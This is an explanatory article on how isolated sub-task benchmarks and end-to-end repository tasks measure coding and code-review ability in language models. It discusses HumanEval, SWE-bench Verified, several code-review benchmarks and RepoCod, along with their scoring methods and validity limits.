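# Isolated sub-task benchmarks and end-to-end repository tasks as measures of coding-model ability

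## What isolated and end-to-end coding benchmarks test

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a method for scoring the answers, usually by running them. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models, and AI companies publish the scores when they release a new model. The tasks range from writing a single function of a few lines to fixing a bug in a project of several hundred thousand lines, given a bug report.

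An isolated sub-task benchmark tests one piece of software work, using inputs prepared in advance and scoring the output on its own. An end-to-end task gives the model a goal and requires it to carry out every step up to a finished result. Critics of isolated tests argue that a model can do well on the pieces and still fail at the whole job.

### One bug report from start to finish

Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks the usernames that people choose when they register. It compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits, underscores and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so the check accepted names with an invisible newline at the end. Grosse reported this bug in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, and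 named the module that needed the change.

Whoever took on this report first had to understand why a `$` lets a newline pass. They then had to find the code, which was two small classes in one file, in a project with about 335,000 lines of Python in version 4.2. They had to change two lines and test the result. The project's tests, which Debian's *test_validators.py* reproduces, check that each class accepts a list of valid names, such as "joe" and "René", and rejects a list of invalid ones, including a name that ends with a newline.

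The last step was review. A contributor submitted a patch (a set of changes to a project's files) as a pull request, which lets a project review proposed changes before merging them. A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. The contributor found that `^` and `\A` behave alike here and put the `^` back. The code that Django publishes today therefore begins with `^` and ends with `\Z`, which differs slightly from Grosse's proposal.

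Each of these steps can be tested on its own. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Atlas, a benchmark with 124 tasks that test understanding through questions about a codebase and 90 that test writing tests. Another 70 test refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. All of these tasks use real projects, so they are both repository-level tasks and isolated sub-tasks. HumanEval, a much older benchmark, tests only code writing. Researchers have proposed benchmarks for review, but none has been widely adopted, according to Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* in Communications of the ACM. SWE-bench Verified covers nearly the whole process, from the report to the tested patch, but not review.

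### HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a docstring that describes what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, which must pass all of the problem's hidden automated tests. Problems have an average of 7.7 tests each.

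The problems range from trivial to fiddly. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues had built, succeeded in 90% of attempts at adding 1 to every number in a list, 17% at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% at writing the function that undoes a simple letter-shuffling cipher. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, and that code would already have included published exercises. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data is called contamination.

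The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula simplifies to c/n when k = 1. A problem with 34 correct answers in 200 therefore has a pass@1 of 0.17, but its pass@10 is about 0.85, so it matters which one a table reports. In 2021, Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1 and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. GPT-3, a general model of the time, solved none of the problems. HumanEval is now saturated, meaning the leading models have almost no room left to improve on it.

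SWE-bench Verified is drawn from a larger benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which kept 2,294 of about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Each one resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes average 33 changed lines. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

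The model receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. A program then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests, those that failed before the human repair and those that passed both before and after it. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes. A model cannot open files or run commands by itself, so it works inside a harness, software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. This makes the model a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The official SWE-bench leaderboard includes a comparison in which every model uses the same minimal harness, which provides only a command line.

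Most of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified are small. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists scores ranging from 22.4% for a system from April 2024 to 79.2% for one from December 2025.

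The username bug is one of the 500, and Johnson and Helm printed summaries of how two agents dealt with it. Both agents understood the cause, found the two classes and made the same two-line change. One agent wrote two scripts to reproduce the bug, and both crashed. It then checked the new pattern with a third script, never ran Django's own tests, and left all three scripts in the project. The other agent showed that the old pattern accepted the bad name and the new one rejected it, ran the 494 tests for Django's login code, and left no extra files behind. The hidden tests run on the finished code, so they cannot distinguish the careful agent from the careless one when the two repairs are identical. Neither agent raised the reviewer's question about a newline at the start of a username.

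### Three kinds of isolation

"Isolated" can mean that a test removes the surrounding code, the other steps of the work, or the chance to act, see the result and try again. HumanEval removes all three, but many tests remove only one.

| Test | Surrounding code | Other steps of the work | Chance to act and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | removed | removed | removed |
| HumanEvalFix, run with an agent | removed | mostly removed | kept |
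| SWE-bench with the right files supplied | partly kept | finding removed | removed |
| SWE-Atlas | kept | mostly removed | kept |
| SWE-bench Verified, run with an agent | kept | kept, except review | kept |

Early results on SWE-bench suggest how much each removal matters. The models of 2023 could not take in a whole project, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to choose the files, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks. This was partly because of the search, which at one typical setting returned none of the files changed in the human repair for almost half the tasks. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%. When they also hid most of the code that was not near the lines to be changed, it solved 5.9%. Finding the code was a real obstacle, but Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the tasks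 when it was shown the right lines.

Letting the model act made a larger difference. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a harness in which it could search, edit and run code and correct itself. It solved 12.47% of SWE-bench, up from 1.31% when it answered in one go from files retrieved by search. The agent also chose its own files and had commands designed for it, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of acting. On a subset of 300 tasks, the model solved 2.67% in one go, 11% with a plain command line and 18% with the full harness, so a little over half of the gain came without special tools.

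Chen and colleagues treated 100 separate attempts at a HumanEval problem as an approximation of this cycle of running and fixing code. The approximation is weak because the model never sees an error message and starts each attempt from scratch. HumanEvalFix, a set of short broken functions to repair, comes closer when an agent works on it, because the agent can run the function and see what goes wrong. However, the functions are still not part of a larger project.

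### Four ways a score can mislead

The most obvious mistake is to overestimate a model's ability from its score on isolated tasks. HumanEvalFix and SWE-bench both test bug fixing. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent harness repaired 87.7% of the Python functions in HumanEvalFix and 12.47% of the issues in SWE-bench. Taking the HumanEvalFix score as the share of real bugs the agent could fix would overstate that share by a factor of seven.

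Benchmark scores can also rank models in the wrong order, which matters to a reader who only wants to pick the best one. When models answered SWE-bench in one go, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo by 3.79% to 1.31%. When both worked as agents, GPT-4 Turbo led by 12.47% to 10.46%, though Yang and colleagues had developed their harness with GPT-4 Turbo, which may have helped it. With more than a handful of models, researchers measure how well two rankings agree using a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. A test can give scores that are far too high and still rank models correctly. For example, if every model scored 60 points higher on small problems than on real issues, both would produce the same ranking.

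Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct, self-contained functions, and its HumanEval score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. The higher score doesn't show whether the training also made Codex better at finding a fault in Django. Improvement on one kind of task after training on another is called transfer, and testing for it requires measuring both tasks before and after the training. Two tests may rank today's models identically even if training on one does nothing for the other, for instance because large, well-made models happen to be good at both.

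Finally, a score can mislead readers about why a model failed. Brand and Denain ran DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified with their own harness and got 33%, while its developer, DeepSeek, reported 57.6% with a different harness. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models were often unable to call the tools they had, and every such run was counted as unsolved. A low score may therefore reflect failed tool calls rather than poor programming. This misreading is more likely with end-to-end tests than with isolated ones, because an end-to-end run can go wrong at more points but still gets only one result.

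### Construct validity

Psychologists and other social scientists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Berndt and colleagues apply the idea to coding benchmarks and divide it into several forms of evidence, of which three matter most here.

Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. Brand and Denain cite a count in which 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings. The benchmark therefore covers bug fixing decently but software engineering poorly, since software engineering also includes designing systems and working out what a client wants. Convergent validity is how well a test's results agree with those of related tests. If two benchmarks are meant to measure bug fixing in real projects, one in Python and one in Java, models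 that do well on the first should mostly do well on the second. If they don't, it is doubtful that both benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Predictive validity is how well a test predicts an outcome outside the test. A software team might check whether its reviewers merge patches from higher-scoring models more often.

The same limits apply to repository-level benchmarks. Berndt and colleagues examined eight coding benchmarks that AI companies had used in reports on their newest models by October 2026. Only two came with an explicit statement of the ability they were supposed to measure, so the researchers had to infer it for the other six. Seven rely on pass rates, which are evidence that a model can implement a described change. Berndt and colleagues point out that pass rates don't show whether the model can understand requirements, design a system, review someone else's code or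 maintain old code.

### The charge against isolated tests, and the case for them

The most common complaint about isolated tests is that they don't resemble real work. Chandra compares HumanEval's problems to coding puzzles, which engineers rarely face outside of preparing for job interviews, and Brand and Denain make a similar objection to benchmarks of self-contained puzzles. A test can look unlike the work and still predict performance well, so the stronger objection is that isolated tests supply prepared inputs. Each step in an isolated test starts from correct material, whereas each step in a real repair starts from whatever the model produced in the step before. A wrong diagnosis leads the model to the wrong file, where even a flawless edit won't fix the bug. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, and errors are independent and final, it will finish only 59% of jobs.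 Real errors are neither independent nor final, because an agent that runs the tests can notice a mistake and go back, so the true figure might be higher or lower, and five separate scores of 90% don't show which. Critics make the same objection to code review tests that score a single comment or revision by itself.

Isolated tests, however, cost less to run, since an answer to a HumanEval problem is one short piece of text. Johnson and Helm put the cost of one agent run at about 2 dollars and note that a full benchmark can exceed 2,000 dollars, which is expensive for a developer who wants to check a model every few days during training. Isolated tests are also easier to repeat. The model-testing company Vals AI notes that SWE-bench takes heavy computing resources to reproduce and that its scores reflect the harness as well as the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, now labeled "Flawed",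 covers only the 484 of 500 tasks that the research group has validated on its own machines. Small tests can also locate a weakness. *CodeEval* (2026), a problem set built for that purpose, gives every problem a topic and one of three levels of difficulty, so a poor result points to something a developer can work on. Using very small problems, Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that Codex struggled when a docstring described a long chain of operations.

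## Code review split into parts and judged whole

SWE-bench Verified does not test code review, and most benchmarks that do cover only one part of it. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, argued that such partial tests have created a "reality gap" between models' scores and their usefulness in practice. To close it, they built a benchmark in which a model reads a change from a real project and writes the whole review. Their case against isolated tests is unusually explicit, but their experiments support only some of it.

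### CodeReviewer's three tasks

CodeReviewer, a language model and dataset that Li and colleagues released in 2022, is the clearest example of the older practice. It splits code review into three tasks: predicting whether a change needs a reviewer's comment, writing the comment, and revising the code to satisfy a human reviewer's comment. In each task, the model receives a single hunk, meaning one continuous block of changed lines.

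*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 328,000 hunks for judging changes, 138,000 pairs of hunk and comment for writing comments, and 176,000 revisions for refining code, all from 1,161 open-source projects in nine languages. Judging a change is a yes-or-no question, so it has a right answer. For the other two tasks, researchers compared the model's text with what the human had written.

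Splitting a review into hunks can make one part of the work impossible and barely affect another. If CodeReviewer had reviewed the Django username repair, seeing only the two changed lines, it could not have raised the real reviewer's objection, which concerned a case missing from the tests. Code refinement would have been a fairer task, because restoring the `^` required knowledge of Python but not of the rest of Django.

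### The case for judging a review whole

Guo and colleagues make three complaints about such tests. The first, task fragmentation, is that the tests cover comment writing or code refinement separately, whereas a human reviewer works out the original problem, looks for faults in the change and writes a coherent review. They argue that separate tests can't evaluate the reasoning that connects these steps. The second, context poverty, is that the tests leave out the pull request's description, the issue it resolves and the rest of the project, so the model has no information about what the change was for. The third, evaluation narrowness, is that the tests score comments by how closely they resemble human ones. A wrong suggestion can therefore score as well as a sound one in similar words, and the score doesn't depend on whether the comment is attached to the right line.

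Research on human reviewers supports part of this. For *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, 2025), researchers observed and interviewed ten experienced reviewers during 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers typically built up context first, then read the code, tested it and managed the discussion, adapting their approach as they went. People, at least, seem to treat review as one connected activity. Showing that tests of the parts are misleading would still require comparing scores on the parts with scores on the whole.

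### What CodeFuse-CR-Bench contains

The benchmark has 601 instances from 70 Python projects. Guo and colleagues started from the 1,000 most-starred Python projects on GitHub and kept active ones with at least 1,500 pull requests. They took merged pull requests that closed an issue and picked one commit from each, using a point system that favored commits whose review comments had led to changes. Two of the researchers then chose the final instances by hand from about 40,000 candidates. They removed comments that were unlikely to change the code under review, such as praise, questions, formatting requests and requests for more tests. They would probably have removed the objection to the Django repair too, although it made the contributor reconsider the pattern.

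The model receives the issue text, the contents of some code files and the patch. It answers once, without tools, in a fixed format that includes a list of defects, each with a file, a line and a comment. Each instance also stores the pull request's title and description, but the prompt Guo and colleagues describe includes neither, even though they criticize older benchmarks partly for missing descriptions.

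The benchmark includes more of the surrounding code than CodeReviewer does and combines finding a problem with describing it. The model still can't run anything, and it doesn't revise the code. It also never has to decide that a change is fine, because every instance has at least one human comment that the researchers judged worth making. Guo and colleagues call this end-to-end evaluation, but it stops at the written review and has no real counterpart to two of CodeReviewer's three tasks.

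### How five measurements become one score

Half of the total comes from rule-based checks, which compare the model's review with the human one. The first check is location:

location = 0.70 × file + 0.15 × line + 0.15 × hunk

The file term is 1 if the model names the same file as the human reviewer and 0 otherwise. The line term is 1 for the exact line, drops by 0.1 for each line of distance up to five, and is 0.1 beyond that. The hunk term is 1 if both comments fall in the same block of changes. A comment three lines off in the right hunk gets 0.955, and one in a different part of the right file still gets at least 0.715. The patch lists the files it changes, so a model can earn much of this score without finding the fault.

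The second check is BLEU, a measure that researchers first used for machine translation. It counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's comment also occur in the human's. If pₙ is the share of n-word runs that match, then in its usual form

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for comments shorter than the human's. If no run of four words matches, p₄ is zero and so is the whole score.

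*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this does to a good review. In a change to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, a human reviewer noticed that a new check would crash on the input `[1]` because it accessed the contents of the first row before confirming that the row was a sequence. Codex (OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model of that name) made the same point and named two more inputs that would fail, but the BLEU score between the two comments was 0.

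The third check, defect matching, handles reviews with several comments. A program compares each of the model's comments with every human comment, averages the location and BLEU scores for each pair, and counts a match if the best pair passes a threshold. Precision is the share of the model's comments that match, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of human comments. F1 combines the two:

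F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a good F1 by commenting on every line, which raises recall but sharply lowers precision, or by making one safe remark and missing everything else. The defect score is the average of this F1 and the mean similarity of the best pairs. The rule-based score is the average of location, BLEU and defect matching. BLEU, which Guo and colleagues criticize as superficial, therefore directly makes up a sixth of the total and also influences the defect score.

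The other half of the total is judged quality, which is the average of scores from two models. One is a reward model, trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on about 289,000 examples from GitHub and labeled a review as good if its comments had been resolved and the lines they referred to had changed. The other is OpenAI's o3, which scores each review on how it handles functionality, quality, style and documentation.

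The reward model classified 75.03% of held-out examples correctly, with an F1 of 80.64%. About 60% of the collected examples were good, so if the held-out portion had the same mix, a program that always answered "good" would already be right 60% of the time and reach an F1 of about 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, was right 51.30% of the time on the same task.

### Results for seven models

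Guo and colleagues gave seven models the patch and all the files the pull request changed. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show how the scoring works in practice. The last column below is the unweighted average of the first two.

| Model | Judged quality | Rule-based checks | Published total | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
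| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.65 | 29.47 | 52.37 | 46.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.67 | 33.31 | 47.46 | 46.99 |
| Kimi K2 | 62.11 | 20.81 | 46.77 | 41.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 58.69 | 28.34 | 42.51 | 43.52 |
| GPT-5 | 64.80 | 18.30 | 41.96 | 41.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.10 | 24.30 | 40.45 | 41.20 |
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 8.10 | 35.47 | 31.34 |

GPT-5 got the highest score for judged quality, 64.80, and the second-lowest on the rule-based checks, 18.30. Guo and colleagues take such splits as proof that a review needs several kinds of measurement. They may be right, but the split doesn't show that GPT-5's reviews were bad. A model that always named the human reviewer's file would get at least 0.715 for location, which alone adds about 24 points to the rule-based score, more than GPT-5's total. GPT-5 must often have commented on a different file, which might be a valid point that the human didn't make, or given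 a location that the program couldn't read, which is a formatting failure. The judged score isn't neutral either, since half of it comes from o3, another OpenAI model.

The published totals are a bigger problem. The paper defines the total as the average of the two scores, yet none of the seven totals equals that average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's is almost six points too high. No other fixed weighting works either, because Gemini's total would require a 67% weight on judged quality and DeepSeek's would require 47%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its main finding, that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best reviewer overall, depends on it. A plain average puts Claude Sonnet 4 ahead by 0.43 points, a margin so small that the two seem about level.

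### Whether more context made reviews better

A lack of project context does not appear to be what held the models back. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing the full set of changed files with one, three or five files that a keyword search had matched to the issue text. Six of the seven models scored higher with a single retrieved file than with all the changed files. Qwen3-235B rose from 40.45 to 47.29 and DeepSeek V3.1 from 42.51 to 48.13, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, fell by 0.13. With five retrieved files, all seven did worse than with the full set of changed files.

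The most likely explanation is that irrelevant code distracts a model from the patch. These numbers are published totals, so the unexplained arithmetic affects them too. Every prompt included the issue and the patch, but no run left out code files entirely, so the experiment shows that adding files can hurt, not that a model could do without them. The smaller context hardly changed the order of the seven models, though. Only GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B swapped places, for a rank correlation of 0.96, so a team choosing between the models would have learned nearly the same thing from the test with less context.

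Guo and colleagues also ran their reward model without the reviewed file. Its accuracy fell from 75.03% to 74.30%, so the model got nearly all the information it used from the comment, its location and the patch. This test only covered recognizing a good comment, and writing one may well require more context.

### Scores on the parts and on the whole

Task fragmentation is the most important criticism for isolated tests, but the paper contains no experiment on it. Guo and colleagues never ran their seven models on separate tasks like CodeReviewer's. They compare their benchmark with older ones by listing which fields each dataset includes, such as the issue text or the commit message. This shows that the older tests left out information, but not whether models' scores on the separate tasks were too high or ranked the models in the wrong order.

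An earlier benchmark, *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did make this kind of comparison for one stage of review. It tested 72 models on 900 real review comments, asking them both to revise the code in response and to answer multiple-choice questions about the steps involved. In one example, the code generated a list of Python versions with a loop, and the reviewer said they would prefer the versions written out and wondered about adding 3.11. The model had to say whether the comment asked for code to be added, deleted or modified, then which line it referred to, and then which of four revisions was correct.

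Lin and colleagues reason that a model able to write the right revision should at least be able to recognize it. They report that the questions revealed specific weaknesses in understanding that the revision scores did not distinguish, which is a point in favor of splitting a task. The split also has the weakness that critics of isolated tests describe, because each question is posed as if the previous one had been answered correctly.

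### Models trained on fragments, tested on full pull requests

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the gap for review comments. The researchers collected 1,000 pull requests from the 12 projects behind SWE-bench. Half needed at least one change and half needed none, so any comment on the second half counts as a false alarm. They tested several systems, including CodeReviewer and Llama-Reviewer, which were both trained on single hunks. They gave these two each pull request hunk by hunk and joined the comments into one review. A language model then checked which of the known problems appeared in the review.

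CodeReviewer had a precision of 4.19% and a recall of 11.35%, for an F1 of about 6.13%. Llama-Reviewer's F1 was 7.22%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models optimized for isolated hunks fail at reviewing a full pull request, but their other results suggest that this conclusion is too simple.

| System | Model | What it reads | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | CodeT5, trained on hunks | one hunk at a time | 4.19 | 11.35 | 6.13 |
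| Llama-Reviewer | Llama 7B, trained on hunks | one hunk at a time | 4.28 | 23.08 | 7.22 |
| Hybrid-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | pull request and automated code warnings | 2.83 | 20.44 | 4.97 |
| LLM-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | pull request | 8.02 | 21.29 | 11.65 |
| SWR-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | pull request, with access to the project | 9.93 | 19.14 | 13.07 |
| PR-Review | Qwen 2.5 7B | pull request | 8.87 | 16.86 | 11.63 |
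| PR-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | pull request | 16.65 | 23.18 | 19.38 |

CodeReviewer builds on CodeT5, a small model from 2021, and Llama-Reviewer on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The closest comparison is between Llama-Reviewer and Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer model of the same size. Qwen got an F1 of 11.63% in PR-Review, a tool with a carefully written prompt, which is 4.4 points higher than Llama-Reviewer. Model size doesn't explain this difference. It could come from newer training, the better prompt or reading the whole pull request, and the experiment can't separate these. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored another 7.75 points higher in the same tool, which can't be due to fragmentation, because both models read the whole pull request.

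The review tool affects scores even more than the model does. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.38% in PR-Review but only 4.97% in Hybrid-Review, where it also received the output of programs that scan code for suspicious patterns. Although it is a large modern model and had the whole pull request, it did worse there than the small 2022 model trained on hunks. A model can therefore score low on SWR-Bench without having been trained on fragments.

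Llama-Reviewer found 23.08% of the known problems, almost exactly the same recall as Gemini 2.5 Pro in PR-Review. Its F1 was much lower because it made 4.7 wrong comments per pull request, compared with Gemini's 1.1. CodeReviewer's first task was to decide which hunks need no comment, but the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe doesn't mention that step. If they left it out, they assembled a whole review from only one of its parts, and some of the wrong comments come from the way they assembled it. A cleaner experiment would train one model on hunks and a copy of it on full pull requests, or run a modern model both ways.

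On SWR-Bench, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38.35% of the problems in pull requests with one known problem, but only 8.88% in those with five or more. The precision of its comments did not fall in the same way, so the tool seems to stop after a few good comments. A test of single hunks, or any test with one problem per item, would miss this weakness.

Its evidence on context is mixed. The researchers examined 100 false alarms about how code behaves and attributed 48% to a lack of contextual understanding. In their example, a tool warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same commit had explicitly created it with the right one. The information was already in the patch, so a larger prompt would not have helped. Letting models explore the whole project also made little difference. SWR-Agent, which could do so, averaged an F1 of 12.61% across Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude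 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 11.66% for LLM-Review, which saw only the pull request.

The results strongly support Guo and colleagues on evaluation narrowness. Three experts chose the better review in each of 1,000 pairs, and Zeng and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare these choices with those of automatic methods. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Matching reviews against a list of known problems gave values of 0.53 to 0.62, about the same as the agreement between two experts. BLEU gave −0.35 to −0.41, so it tended to give the higher score to the review that the experts had rejected. It also ranked CodeReviewer first, because that system's short, chatty comments resemble what human reviewers write.

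This also casts doubt on the scoring in CodeFuse-CR-Bench, which uses both BLEU and marks from a language model. When Zeng and colleagues had a model mark reviews from 1 to 10, its agreement with the experts was only 0.31 to 0.45. The comparison isn't exact, because much of BLEU's failure came from comparing long, structured reports with brief human remarks. CodeFuse-CR-Bench compares individual comments, so the difference in format should be smaller.

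### Review benchmarks of 2026

Zhang and colleagues judged code reviews by running tests instead of comparing text. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, builds on the dataset behind CodeFuse-CR-Bench, which by then held 671 pull requests. The researchers turned human review comments into automated tests that fail on the original patch and pass once the problem is fixed. A review tool writes comments, a coding agent revises the patch to address them, and the tests run on the result. This links comment writing and code refinement, which CodeReviewer tested separately. To make sure that failures came from the review and not the coding agent, the researchers kept only cases that the same agent could solve when given the human comment. That left 234 tests in 184 pull requests.

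The tests in c-CRAB come from human reviewers' comments, so human reviewers score 100% by construction. Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Together, the four tools passed 41.5%. Two annotators who read a sample of 92 comments from the tools still judged 84% of them useful. The tools' comments mostly raised different issues from those the human reviewers had raised.

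The ranking is also less reliable than it looks. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code under review, and on those Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent tied at 38.1%. The other 192 check the source text for an expected change. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field without a length limit. Claude Code pointed out the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, and failed because the test checked for a particular field type. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong comments. Claude Code made 1,336 comments and passed about 75 tests, while Codex made 324 and passed about 47, so a team that wants fewer unhelpful comments might prefer Codex even though it ranked last.

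To get a dependable answer key for *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own version of each change and compared it with the code that the project had merged. The differences became a checklist of points that a good review should raise. The benchmark covers 2,500 pull requests, a tenth of them without faults, in five languages. Among models without special training, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 34.23 out of 100, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 22.50. On a version of BLEU that counts only single words, the two scored almost the same, at 11.50 and 10.51. The prompts include descriptions and linked issues, but every change is confined to one file. The faults are also a language model's mistakes, which may differ from people's.

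Fragmentation and missing context are separate problems, and two other benchmarks treat them separately. Unlike CodeFuse-CR-Bench, *AACR-Bench* (2026) gives models the same review task with and without relevant code. It also lets Claude Code look up what it needs. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) deliberately isolates one sub-task but provides rich context. The model has to decide whether the technical claim in a single review comment is correct, and it can search the project for evidence. This is a useful sub-task because review tools produce many false alarms.

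The field has moved toward judging reviews whole. Khan and colleagues surveyed 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 and sorted the work into 18 tasks. They found 14 datasets from before large language models that tested understanding of code changes, such as identifying which other code a change would affect, but only one in papers on large language models. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets test what the survey calls peer review, which is mostly writing comments. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers now treat understanding a change as part of writing comments on it.

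They see drawbacks in this as well as progress. They want benchmarks that run the revised code, as the later c-CRAB does, and new tests for the tasks that have disappeared, such as predicting the effects of a change or noticing that a commit should be split in two. For code revision, they ask for separate results on refactoring, documentation, correctness and speed, because a single score doesn't show which of these a model can handle. They classify CodeFuse-CR-Bench itself under comment generation, as a test at the level of single chunks of code.

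## Moving from single functions to classes in real projects

The evidence that critics of isolated tests cite most often comes from writing code, not reviewing it. Several research groups have found that models that solve over 90% of HumanEval's short functions do much worse on code from real projects. In the two experiments this section examines most closely, however, the model writes only one function or one class and never has to find, test or correct anything, so a failure to connect the steps of a job can't explain the drop in performance.

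### RepoCod

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, introduced RepoCod, a set of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. They deleted the body of each function and kept its opening line and docstring. The model wrote a new body, and a program inserted it into the project and ran the developers' tests for that function, which averaged 314 per function. About half (498) of the functions use code from other files in the project, 177 use code only from their own file, and 305 use no other code in the project. The projects average 2,610 files, too many for most models of the time to read, so the researchers selected some of the code to show the models.

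GPT-4o scored highest of the ten models, at about 27%, whereas leading models scored about 90% on HumanEval. All ten date from 2023 or 2024, and scores for newer models are hard to find, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. A breakdown of GPT-4o's results is still useful because it compares the same functions with and without project code.

| Project code shown to GPT-4o | Functions using nothing else in the project (%) | Functions using their own file (%) | Functions using other files (%) | All (%) |
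|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| The functions that the human solution calls | 35.1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| The rest of the file | 39.3 | 35.0 | 16.3 | 26.8 |
| Functions found by keyword search | 39.3 | 31.1 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Functions found by similarity of meaning | 44.6 | 36.7 | 12.9 | 27.0 |

Given no project code, GPT-4o solved only 23.6% of the RepoCod functions that use nothing else in their project. HumanEval's functions don't depend on a project either, so most of the drop from 90% on HumanEval occurs even when a function needs no other project code. RepoCod's functions are harder in themselves, with human solutions that average 332 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% of the functions whose solutions are longer than 232 tokens.

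Project code raised the overall score from 11.3% to about 27%. It helped even with functions that call nothing else in the project, probably because nearby code shows conventions that the docstring leaves out. In a sample of 30 failures, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's code often failed to check its inputs or got the core logic wrong. Examples from the same project might prevent the missing input checks. The model also did better when shown the whole file than when shown just the functions it needed to call, which again suggests that context provides more than a list of function names.

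### ClassEval and classes from real projects

A class groups several functions, called methods, with the data they share. For ClassEval, a 2023 benchmark, researchers wrote 100 Python classes by hand. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) compares these with 400 classes from real GitHub projects. Half came from CodeSearchNet, an older public collection of code that many models have trained on. The other half came from projects created after March 31, 2025, which was after the tested models' training data ended.

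The seven models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each received a skeleton of the class, with its method names, inputs and docstrings, but nothing else from the project, and wrote the whole class in one answer. The tests came from Pynguin, a program that generates them from existing code. The score was the share of tests passed, which is more forgiving than pass@1 because a class with some faults earns partial credit.

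The models passed 84% to 89% of the tests on ClassEval but only 25% to 34% on real classes. They did about equally well on older and newer real classes. Only GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, showed a statistically significant difference, scoring nine points higher on the newer classes. The models had probably seen code related to the older classes in training, but that didn't seem to help. This is weak evidence about contamination, because CodeSearchNet consists of single functions and the models may never have seen the complete classes.

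The models also failed in different ways on the two kinds of class. The table shows the four most informative error types as a share of all errors on each set.

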